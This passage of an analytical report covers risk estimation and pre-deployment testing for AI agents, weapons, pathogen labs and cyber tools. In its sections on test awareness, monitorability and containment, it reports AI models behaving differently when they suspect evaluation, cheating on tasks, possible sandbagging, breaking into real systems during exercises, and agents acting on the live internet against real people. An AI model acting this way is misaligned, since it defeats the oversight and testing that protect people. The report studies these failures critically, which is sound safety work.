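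Contained tests could help the supply agency choose between two agents and decide what its monitor should look for. They would do much less to narrow the 0.1–10% range for tendency, because that range refers to a year of ordinary work, while the tests use 400 cases designed to provoke a failure.

### Testing a claim that the risk is "low"

Some developers now publish an overall judgement of the risk from their own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first attempt, found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by its models (those contrary to what the developers intended) would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In August 2026 the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Neither rating is a probability, but outsiders can still examine the argument behind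 each one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims, most of which correspond to steps in a risk model:

| Part of the model | Anthropic's claims |
|---|---|
| Capability | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Tendency | Expected harm from known misalignment is low; severe misalignment that is pervasive but undetected is very unlikely; expected harm from undetected misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low |
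| Safeguards and recovery | Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment, and somewhat likely to do so if it is pervasive and undetected |
| Completeness | The threat modelling is sufficient |
| Deliberate tampering | The risk that somebody has engineered misalignment into a model is low |

Anthropic's claim that undetected, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" depends on how it combines four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how the current models were trained, and tests of the current models. It describes the misalignment as "unlikely" based on two of these and only "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two. The stronger conclusion of "very unlikely" requires the lines of evidence to be at least partly independent.

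A hypothetical example shows why. A model is initially judged as likely to be misaligned as not, so the odds of misalignment are 1 to 1. Two lines of evidence each divide those odds by four, and two others each halve them. If all four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 64, a probability of about 1.5%. But if they all depend on tests that a misaligned model could recognise and pass, together they may lower the odds no more than the strongest one would alone, which leaves a probability of 20%.

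METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

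A reviewer can accept the conclusion that a risk is low while rejecting much of the argument for it, because one small factor is enough to make the product small. If the probabilities are 0.1% for capability, 10% for tendency, and 50% each for safeguards failing and recovery failing (again invented), the overall risk is one in 40,000. Raising capability alone to 50% makes it one in 80. A "low" rating that depends on limited capability may therefore not hold for the next model. Anthropic lists two relevant limitations of its argument: models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and capabilities may change suddenly as models grow. Either would undermine the claim that capability is limited, on which METR's agreement mostly rests.

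The review by Jurkovic and colleagues also has limits. They describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to veto publication or redact the text, though it made no redactions. Their agreement is a judgement about a document, so it is weaker evidence than an independent test of the models would be. Access to the internal version was still useful, because examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

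METR's reviews of another part of Anthropic's reports, on the danger of AI automating AI research, show a similar gap between ratings and arguments. In May, METR (2026) did not think the February report adequately supported its conclusion. By November, its reviewers had much more non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

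### What a ministry can take from a company's rating

When a ministry adapts a commercial model, only part of the developer's risk rating carries over. Anthropic's argument about safeguards relies heavily on how it monitors and restricts its own internal use of the models, for example by reviewing code changes and running agents in isolated environments. If the ministry puts the model on a closed military network, it will not have the company's monitoring unless it or a contractor rebuilds it. The ministry therefore has to make its own estimates for the safeguards and recovery steps.

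A ministry can reuse some of the evidence about capability and tendency, but its own changes to the agent may make that evidence out of date. New tools give an agent more ways to cause damage, and further training on military data may alter its behaviour. Because METR's agreement with the rating depended mainly on limited capability, a ministry should be especially wary of applying that rating to a newer model or to an agent with wider access. It also has good reason to ask for the non-public version of the developer's report before signing a contract, since METR's view of the monitoring changed when its reviewers saw such a version.

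### Discipline or false precision?

Critics of numerical AI risk models point to the shortage of data, but their deeper objection is that the models can miss outcomes nobody has listed, a worry *Dark Speculation* raises. A model of the supply agent could include a shutdown, a leak and a corrupted database but omit what actually goes wrong, and its total would still look as exact as a complete model's.

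Even a rate calculated from real events can look more precise than it is. Anthropic found three of its four security incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which suggests a rate of one in 47,000. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four incidents, which suggests one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, although the models had done nothing differently. The relevant rate is how often incidents occur in runs where a model has real internet access but believes it has none, and neither total is a count of those runs.

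Defenders of modelling reply that officials have to decide anyway. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates can't support real trade-offs between risks, costs and benefits. An official who approves an agent without estimating its risk has still judged that risk acceptable, but has given others no figure to challenge. Verbal ratings such as Anthropic's "low" are not obviously safer than numbers, because nobody can measure how far off they are.

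*Dark Speculation* questions estimates but also argues that they can be useful. It cites a US government exercise in which insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium in Atlanta. Nothing like it has happened, but the scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of caesium and the wind, so insurers can work out which of their customers would be affected. For AI, the paper proposes equally detailed scenarios, written by people who are independent of those estimating the probabilities and losses. This separation should make it harder for a vivid story to raise the estimate of its probability. However, the exercise is a better model for estimating losses than likelihood, because insurers can look up what stands near a street corner but have no similar source for how often an AI agent will exceed its authority.

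The supply example suggests that an agency can use these estimates to set research priorities and choose precautions. Tendency accounts for about 45% of the spread in the simulation with unrelated errors (measured on a logarithmic scale), so the agency should put research money there first. It should also keep the backups out of the agent's reach. If this cuts the chance of a failed recovery to 1%, the risk falls tenfold on the original middle values, from one in 33,000 to one in 330,000, and about fiftyfold if the agent is more skilled than expected, from one in 1,100 to about one in 56,000. Without this precaution, the agency couldn't honestly tell a minister that the risk was below one in 1,000, because that answer changes with an untested assumption about dependence.

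## What can testing show before a system is used?

In the supply agent's risk model, experts had to guess most of the range for how often the agent would exceed its authority. A ministry would rather measure this by testing the agent before anyone relies on it. Armed forces have long tested weapons in stages, each closer to real use than the last and usually more expensive per run.

### From simulator to service

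Most programmes begin with simulation because engineers can run thousands of simulated engagements overnight, including some that would be too dangerous to stage. But a simulation contains only what its builders put into it, and they can leave out something important, as the Castle Bravo designers did with lithium-7. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, considers digital models essential but wants testers to check and update them against live data.

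Developmental trials come next. The developer and the programme office use them to look for faults while these are still cheap to fix. For autonomous systems, the Department of Defense (2025) recommends a mixture of live, virtual and constructive testing. Live trials use real people and real equipment, virtual trials use real people and simulated equipment, and constructive trials simulate both. A team testing the hypothetical airbase gun could fly one real helicopter past it while feeding a simulated swarm of drones into its software. The Department also recommends adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail, and runtime assurance, in which separate, simpler software monitors the system and intervenes if it leaves safe limits.

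In operational trials, ordinary crews then use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. A tired crew may not know that a warning on the screen is harmless, even if the designer does. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to run these trials for autonomous systems and others that use AI. Some problems with crews are worth finding before these trials, so the department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testers, covers whether people trust the software too much or too little. It also covers whether the system shows "emergent" behaviour that nobody designed.

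Directive 3000.09 sets the testing standard for autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), trials must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask the operator for further input. After it enters service, units report faults, and if machine learning changes how the system operates, testers must check again that it works as intended and still has its safety features.

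### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Under the rule of three, 3,000 independent runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If one run fails, the number needed rises to about 4,700, and if two fail, to about 6,300. Few programmes can afford so many live trials. If each missile firing cost $1 million, 3,000 firings would cost $3 billion. A programme that fires 30 missiles without a failure can claim, with the same confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

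The arithmetic also requires the runs to be representative, as if somebody had drawn them at random from the system's future service. Suppose the airbase gun completes 3,000 trial runs without a mistake, but only 30 of them involve a helicopter at dusk. Suppose also that the gun fires on the helicopter in 5% of such encounters and makes no other mistakes. The chance that all 30 runs go well is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

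so the gun has about a one-in-five chance of a perfect record. If it then goes to a base where a fifth of all encounters are with helicopters at dusk, its failure rate will be 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. That is ten times the bound that the 3,000 runs seemed to support.

Testers can reduce this danger by reporting results separately for each difficult condition. The 30 dusk runs support a bound of only about 10% on the failure rate at dusk, so an official would know not to rely on the gun then. But the number of runs needed rises quickly, because a bound of one in 1,000 in each of ten conditions takes 30,000 runs. The danger is greater in war, because an enemy who discovers that the gun performs badly at dusk will attack at dusk, making that condition more common than it would be by chance.

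Changing the model restarts the count of test runs. If engineers replace a bolt with a slightly stronger one, they can usually explain why the earlier trials still apply. But retraining a neural network may alter millions of numbers at once, so the old runs tested a different network. A network that improves at recognising drones may get worse at recognising helicopters. If testers manage 50 runs a day and the developer retrains the gun's network every 30 days, no version completes more than 1,500 runs, and the best available bound is one in 500.

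A team can reduce this problem by replaying recorded sensor data through each new version overnight. Replays will reveal many new mistakes, but they can't show how an enemy pilot or the gun's own crew would have reacted to a decision that the old version never made. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that suitable methods are still emerging.

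### Patriot in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot missile battery is old by AI standards, but its record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq is still the clearest case of a largely automatic weapon meeting conditions unlike those its crews had prepared for. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, found that Patriot did well at its job in the war, which was to shoot down ballistic missiles. Its crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success.

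Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22–23 March, a battery attacked a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Register (2004) recounts that on 2 April two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

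Before the war, the Army had tested Patriot under narrower conditions than it would face in Iraq. In the initial operational trials, the Army had only one simulator to feed artificial targets into a battery's equipment, so it could test only one battery at a time. In Iraq, about 60 American and allied fire units operated alongside a huge number of friendly aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Army admitted in a briefing after the war that officers controlling Patriot's fire had spent 12 years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

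The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed "very poorly". Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot was also largely automatic, and its operators were trained to trust its software. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but this war had 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles.

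That ratio strongly affects how much crews should trust Patriot when it identifies a missile. If Patriot recognised every real missile and mistook a friendly aircraft for one on only one sortie in 10,000, a trial with 100 missiles and 100 aircraft would give testers about a 1% chance of seeing the mistake even once. Over 41,000 sorties, Patriot would make about four such mistakes on average, alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the "missiles" on the crews' screens would be friendly aircraft. An operator who had learned to trust the software in the trial would be wrong to trust it as much in the war, even though it would be equally accurate in both.

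No practical trial could have measured the shootdown rate directly. Two aircraft were shot down in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,500. Showing that the rate was lower than that would have taken more than 60,000 sorties without a shootdown, which is more than were flown in the whole war. At that rate, an exercise with 1,000 sorties would have had a 95% chance of ending without one.

Much smaller exercises were enough to reveal the weak identification system. The Board wrote that the system's poor performance had shown up repeatedly in training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. The British inquiry into the Tornado also pointed to a failure of the aircraft's own identification system, and to an inexperienced Patriot crew that relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped it recognise the aircraft. The Patriot case only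 partly shows the limits of testing, because exercises had exposed one of the main causes and the armed forces went to war without fixing it.

The Board recommended repairing the identification system, sharing more information between air-defence units, setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control. Requiring an operator to approve each shot may prevent another loss like that of the Tornado, but it will also slow the battery down when a dozen missiles arrive together. The choice of trial can therefore decide the design, because automation will perform better in trials that contain only missiles and operator control will perform better when many friendly aircraft are present.

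### When the system suspects a test

The Patriot missile system could not distinguish a test range from a war. A frontier AI model may detect clues in its instructions or surroundings that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently. In an earlier case, Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to detect the official emissions test and to cut pollution fully only during it. Engineers designed that deception deliberately, but similar behaviour can arise in an AI model from training without anybody intending it.

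On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that several properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This figure appears in a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

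UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) infers that monitoring a model in use, by checking its actions and written reasoning, is still worthwhile, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. But it sees no sign that the trend towards harder monitoring will reverse by itself, and it expects that monitors may reliably catch less in future. It also argues that monitoring matters more now that developers cannot guarantee how their models will behave. Governments would therefore need monitoring after deployment to make up for weak evidence from earlier testing, even as monitoring itself becomes less reliable.

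The 96% is the share of cases in which the model considered the possibility that it was in a test. It doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was, or how often it changed its behaviour as a result. If the model had the same suspicion in 96% of its real work, the suspicion would not make the test less representative. The important figure is the difference between how the model behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't.

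The worst case is simple to calculate. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and suspects one in 96% of runs. Out of 3,000 clean runs, only 120 are then evidence about its behaviour when it believes the task is real. The bound rises from one in 1,000 to

3/120 = 2.5%

or one in 40. Even that is optimistic if the 120 unsuspecting runs were mostly the easy ones.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some evidence that a model can behave differently when told it is being tested. The experiment used a task in which a model can cheat by taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence hardly affected its predecessor, Fable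 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment with a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the method is good because changing only the clue that the model is being tested lets a tester measure how much that clue matters.

Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. The Claude models that broke into real systems during security exercises made a more dangerous error, because their testers had told them that everything around them was simulated. A ministry therefore can't correct for test awareness by adding a fixed safety margin, because it doesn't know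 whether a test makes a model look better or worse than it is. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so tests may still help a ministry choose between two models, even if the failure rates are unreliable.

Anthropic measures how often awareness of a test affects its models' choices, but gives little or no estimate of whether that awareness makes the choices better or worse, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The company examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three recent models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes its newest models' suspicions of being tested make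 their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Tests of capability have the same weakness. A model that recognises a test of dangerous skills could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that a model might do this to improve its chances of deployment or to escape closer monitoring. Sandbagging would especially weaken an argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited.

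Developers have responded by making tests more realistic. Anthropic builds some scenarios from records of real work inside the company, and OpenAI has models continue real conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI warns that a setting that fools one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The 25 experts UK AISI interviewed for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* were divided over whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving reveal anything meaningful about real use.

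A ministry can avoid guessing which test tasks are representative by giving the supply agent real work without the power to act. The agent proposes each change, and a member of staff decides whether to make it. Such a trial is slow, though, and a month of ordinary requests may contain no situation in which an agent could gain anything by misbehaving.

### Who does the testing

Developers want their systems to pass testing, and so do programme offices that want their weapons in service. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to give the Pentagon a tester with no stake in the result. The armed services still run most trials with their own teams, but DOT&E sets policy, oversees testing of the major programmes and reports on the results.

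In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It had 94 people at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025), and the order also ended its contractor support within seven days. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, about 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion budget it later proposed for 2027.

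The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in the first half of 2026 and published its report on 30 June. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises the findings. The number of programmes DOT&E oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. But the remaining staff told the auditors they were now responsible for more weapons, often outside their fields. The cuts also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, although DOT&E set up new units for cyber and space.

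The auditors concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, but they confirmed no case in which this had happened. The lack of confirmed cases is weak reassurance, because the cuts were recent and affected the office responsible for finding such faults. Outsiders will also find it harder to check, because in August 2026 the office removed its reports from public view, including some that had been available for years. An official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into a profile of American weaknesses (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). The concern is plausible, but two Democratic members of Congress objected that publication helps ensure that serious defects are fixed. Their objection is hard to dismiss, because Patriot's identification system failed in exercise after exercise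 without being repaired.

Governments have less control over how frontier AI is tested, because companies own the models. Britain's institute is the largest public tester. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has a staff of about 100 and £360 million in government funding, and that it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. In April the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

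The institute has no regulatory powers, however, and companies don't tell it how they train their models, which limits what its tests can establish. Engineers who know how a warhead's weak link works can extend the results of 20 tests to fires they didn't test, but testers who see only a model's behaviour have much less basis for extending their results to new situations. Testing is also risky. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests in 2026 after agents in one of them acted against real people.

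In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government earlier access to their top models, up to 30 days before release. A month allows far more tests of software than of a missile, since an agency with enough computers could complete 3,000 runs in a day. But 30 days of access would not make the tests realistic or reveal how the company trained the model.

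Counting from the release date also misses the time a model is used inside the company, which may matter more. In a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November 2026, the British institute warned that companies increasingly run their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them (reported in Inc. Russia, 2026). Officials may therefore learn late what the most capable models can do. The institute also conceded that many of the statistics in its letter came from developers' internal assessments.

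Independent evaluators depend on developers in the same way. METR tested Mythos 5.2 before release, but some of the findings it reported came from Anthropic, including the model's results on internal research tasks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi infers that METR could run few tests of its own. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers expect voluntary sharing to become less reliable as companies have more to lose from openness. They want Congress to fund the American testing centre properly, and officials to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary access fails.

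### The case for fielding faster

Supporters of faster fielding argue that cautious testing moves the danger to the battlefield. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in November 2025. A soldier waiting for a weapon to finish its trials still faces the enemy, with older equipment or none. Testing officials made a related point about software in a presentation, predicting that the advantage in future wars would go to whichever side can fix and improve its software fastest and most reliably (DOT&E, 2024). Combat also provides evidence that no trial can, because the enemy and the mixture of friendly and hostile targets are real.

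The argument for using a system without further testing can be strong. Suppose an airbase gun would save ten lives a year, but there is a one-in-five chance that it has a hidden fault that would kill four people before anyone corrected it. During another year of trials, ten people would die whom the gun would have saved, and the trials would prevent fewer than one death on average, so the ministry should field the gun.

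The answer changes if the fault could be much worse. With a 10% chance that the gun shoots down an airliner with 200 people aboard, the expected loss is 20 lives, and the extra year of trials is worth it if it would probably find the fault. Fielding a system first and correcting it later works when the first accident is small and people can stop the next one, but it works badly when every copy has the same fault and an enemy can trigger it everywhere at once, or when nobody can reverse the first failure.

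Faster fielding also requires more observation in service, because someone has to notice small accidents, work out their cause and withdraw the system if necessary. A government could enlarge its independent test office while shortening its trials. The Pentagon has sped up fielding while shrinking its test office, DOT&E, which as of February 2026 was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the main fast routes into service.

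## How well does containment hold?

Testing a dangerous system or studying a pathogen is safe only if the physical or digital barriers around it hold. These barriers, known collectively as containment, include filters on exhaust vents, showers that workers must take before going home, and networks that give an AI agent no route to the internet. Pathogen laboratories have the longest record with such barriers. Analysts have tried to calculate how often the barriers will fail, and enough pathogens have escaped to test those calculations against experience.

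### Calculating an escape

Foot-and-mouth disease rarely infects people, but it spreads so fast among cattle, pigs and sheep that Britain slaughtered more than six million animals to end an outbreak in 2001. For about half a century, the US government confined its research on the live virus to Plum Island, off the coast of New York. It then chose to build a replacement, the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, in Manhattan, Kansas, a cattle-raising area. Congress withheld construction money until the Department of Homeland Security had assessed the risk of an accidental release and outside experts had reviewed the assessment.

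Analysts build an estimate like this by listing the routes a virus could take out of the building, then multiplying the chances of the failures along each one. One route runs through the workers, who can carry the virus out in their noses and throats. Suppose workers leave the animal rooms 20,000 times a year in total, and (all these figures are invented):

- the worker skips or botches the shower 1 time in 1,000
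- a worker who does so still carries live virus 1 time in 10
- that worker breaks a rule against visiting farms in the next few days 1 time in 100
- an animal on the farm catches the virus 1 time in 10

The expected number of infections per year is

20,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002

or one every 500 years. The result depends heavily on the rate of human error:

| Chance of a faulty shower | Infections expected per year | Chance of at least one in 50 years |
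|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00002 | 0.1% |

An analyst can therefore move from near-certain trouble to near-certain safety by changing one number that nobody has measured. Claiming an error rate as low as one in 100,000 for a daily shower would require very good evidence. Workers who skip the shower may also be more likely to ignore the rule about farms. If they break that rule one time in five, the figure in the middle row rises from 10% to 87%.

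The two official assessments of the Kansas laboratory differed by about as much as the top and bottom rows of this table. The National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academies, concluded in its *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) that the data and methods of the department's 2010 assessment implied a 70% chance of an outbreak during the laboratory's 50-year life, equivalent to about one outbreak every 42 years. These figures cover only the two most dangerous routes, contaminated objects and workers without respiratory protection.

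Even so, the reviewers thought the 2010 assessment might have underestimated the risk. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) points out that the department had left out the daily cleaning of the large animal rooms. The department had also ignored the neighbours, including a university's veterinary clinics and football stadium. Congress ordered a new assessment and again blocked the construction money until the reviewers had seen it.

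The 2012 assessment put the chance of an escape that infects animals at about 0.1% over 50 years, or one in 50,000 per year. This annual estimate was about 1,200 times lower than the earlier one, and improvements to the laboratory's design could hardly explain so large a drop. The National Research Council called the new quantitative framework an important advance, but its reviewers did not believe the result. They thought the department had assumed unsupported and overly optimistic rates of human error, and had mishandled how one failure makes another more likely. Congress was left with an earlier estimate that might be too low and a new one that the reviewers distrusted. The government built the laboratory anyway and held the opening ceremony in 2023.

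Both assessments excluded terrorism and other malicious acts, which is a large exclusion for a government laboratory. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory.

Counting past accidents avoids some of these guesses. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby found records of four worker infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years of high-containment research, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. They assumed that a worker infected with an especially transmissible flu virus would start a widespread outbreak 5–60% of the time. From this they estimated that a laboratory working with such a virus has a 0.01–0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year.

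Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam whose team had done experiments of this kind, replied with a calculation for the team's own laboratory. Fouchier multiplied the effects of vaccinated staff, protective equipment, quarantine and other precautions, and arrived at less than one outbreak in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Fouchier's laboratory may well be much safer than average, but the estimate depends on the assumption that the precautions fail independently, and no laboratory's record could support a figure this low.

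### What got out, and how

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores drifted out of a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, and a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

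Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later gave a second-hand account of the cause. Workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter, nobody had recorded this in the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. If this account is right, an analyst who correctly gave the filter a 99.97% chance of stopping each particle would still have underestimated the laboratory's risk of a leak by assuming that the filter would be in place.

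Foot-and-mouth virus has escaped from a state-run site too. In August 2007 it infected farms near Pirbright in southern England, where a government institute and a vaccine company shared a drainage system. The virus probably leaked from old pipes into the soil, which lorries from a building site then carried onto the roads. People at the site had known for years that the drains needed work but had not agreed on who should pay.

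In 1978, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the US laboratory on Plum Island and infected animals in pens outside, but it never reached the mainland. The sea still worked as a barrier because it was independent of the barriers in the building. The laboratory's replacement, in Kansas, has no equivalent natural barrier.

In 2014 several accidents at US federal laboratories came to light within weeks. A laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta tried to kill samples of anthrax, checked them for growth for only 24 hours, and sent them to laboratories with less protection. A scientist later found live bacteria on plates that had been in the incubator for eight days. Dozens of people might have been exposed, though nobody fell ill. In July, workers clearing a storage room near Washington found vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which still held live virus.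 Officially, only two laboratories in the world had any smallpox. The CDC also disclosed that it had accidentally contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with a deadly one and sent it to the Agriculture Department, where it killed chickens.

A year later the Army discovered that its Dugway Proving Ground had been making the anthrax mistake for more than a decade and had sent live spores to nearly 200 laboratories. In all of these cases, somebody took a pathogen through the barriers on purpose, believing that it was dead or was something else, and no filter, glove or airlock failed. A calculation that covers only leaks and careless exits would leave out this route.

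### Rules for risky pathogen research

After the accidents of 2014, the US government paused funding for certain experiments, often called "gain-of-function" research, that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or help them spread. It replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews in 2017, and in May 2024 it announced a broader policy due to take effect a year later.

Current US policy starts from an executive order that President Trump signed on 5 May 2025. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and ended funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries that the government considers to have inadequate oversight. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write the replacement policy, and the office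 missed that deadline.

Supporters of the research argue that it shows which natural strains to watch and which vaccines to prepare. Critics reply that safer methods could provide much of this knowledge and that an accident could, at worst, cause a pandemic. The critics have the stronger case where a single escape could kill millions, because the disagreement between Lipsitch and Fouchier shows how little anyone can prove about how likely an escape is. But the policy mainly addresses how bad an escape would be, not how often escapes happen. The 2014 accidents with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu all involved natural strains, so a ban on enhancing pathogens would have prevented none of them.

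### Government software on the loose

Governments also hold software that can do harm if it escapes their control. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had wrecked centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. The program spread to around 100,000 computers, about 40% of them outside Iran.

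Most owners of computers infected by Stuxnet suffered little harm. Its developers had restricted the damaging part of the program to equipment like that at Natanz and had set a date after which the program would stop spreading. These limits still worked after the developers lost control of where it spread. Designers of nuclear weapons reason in a similar way when they build a bomb that a fire will disable.

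EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers, had no such limits. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had kept the underlying flaw secret for years so that it could keep exploiting it. A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry attack, which the US and British governments blame on North Korea, used EternalBlue to hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. In June, the Russian military used it in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world. The White House estimated the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion, about seven times the threshold at which Stix and colleagues class a loss of control as more serious than a deviation.

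Unlike a stolen pathogen, which has to be kept alive and grown, a stolen program can be copied for free, and nobody can recall the copies. The only effective remedy was to repair the computers. This is why the US government has a formal process, whose rules it published in November 2017, for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it secret. An agency can use a flaw for longer if it stays secret, but thieves then have more time to find the tool that exploits it before anyone is protected.

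### The British incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks. One method is a cyber range, a simulated network in which an AI agent tries to find a protected piece of data. In July 2026, AISI compared an old range with a new one, using a total of 122 runs across seven models.

AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute gave the agents access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity so that it could measure the models' full abilities. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, in a single run, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

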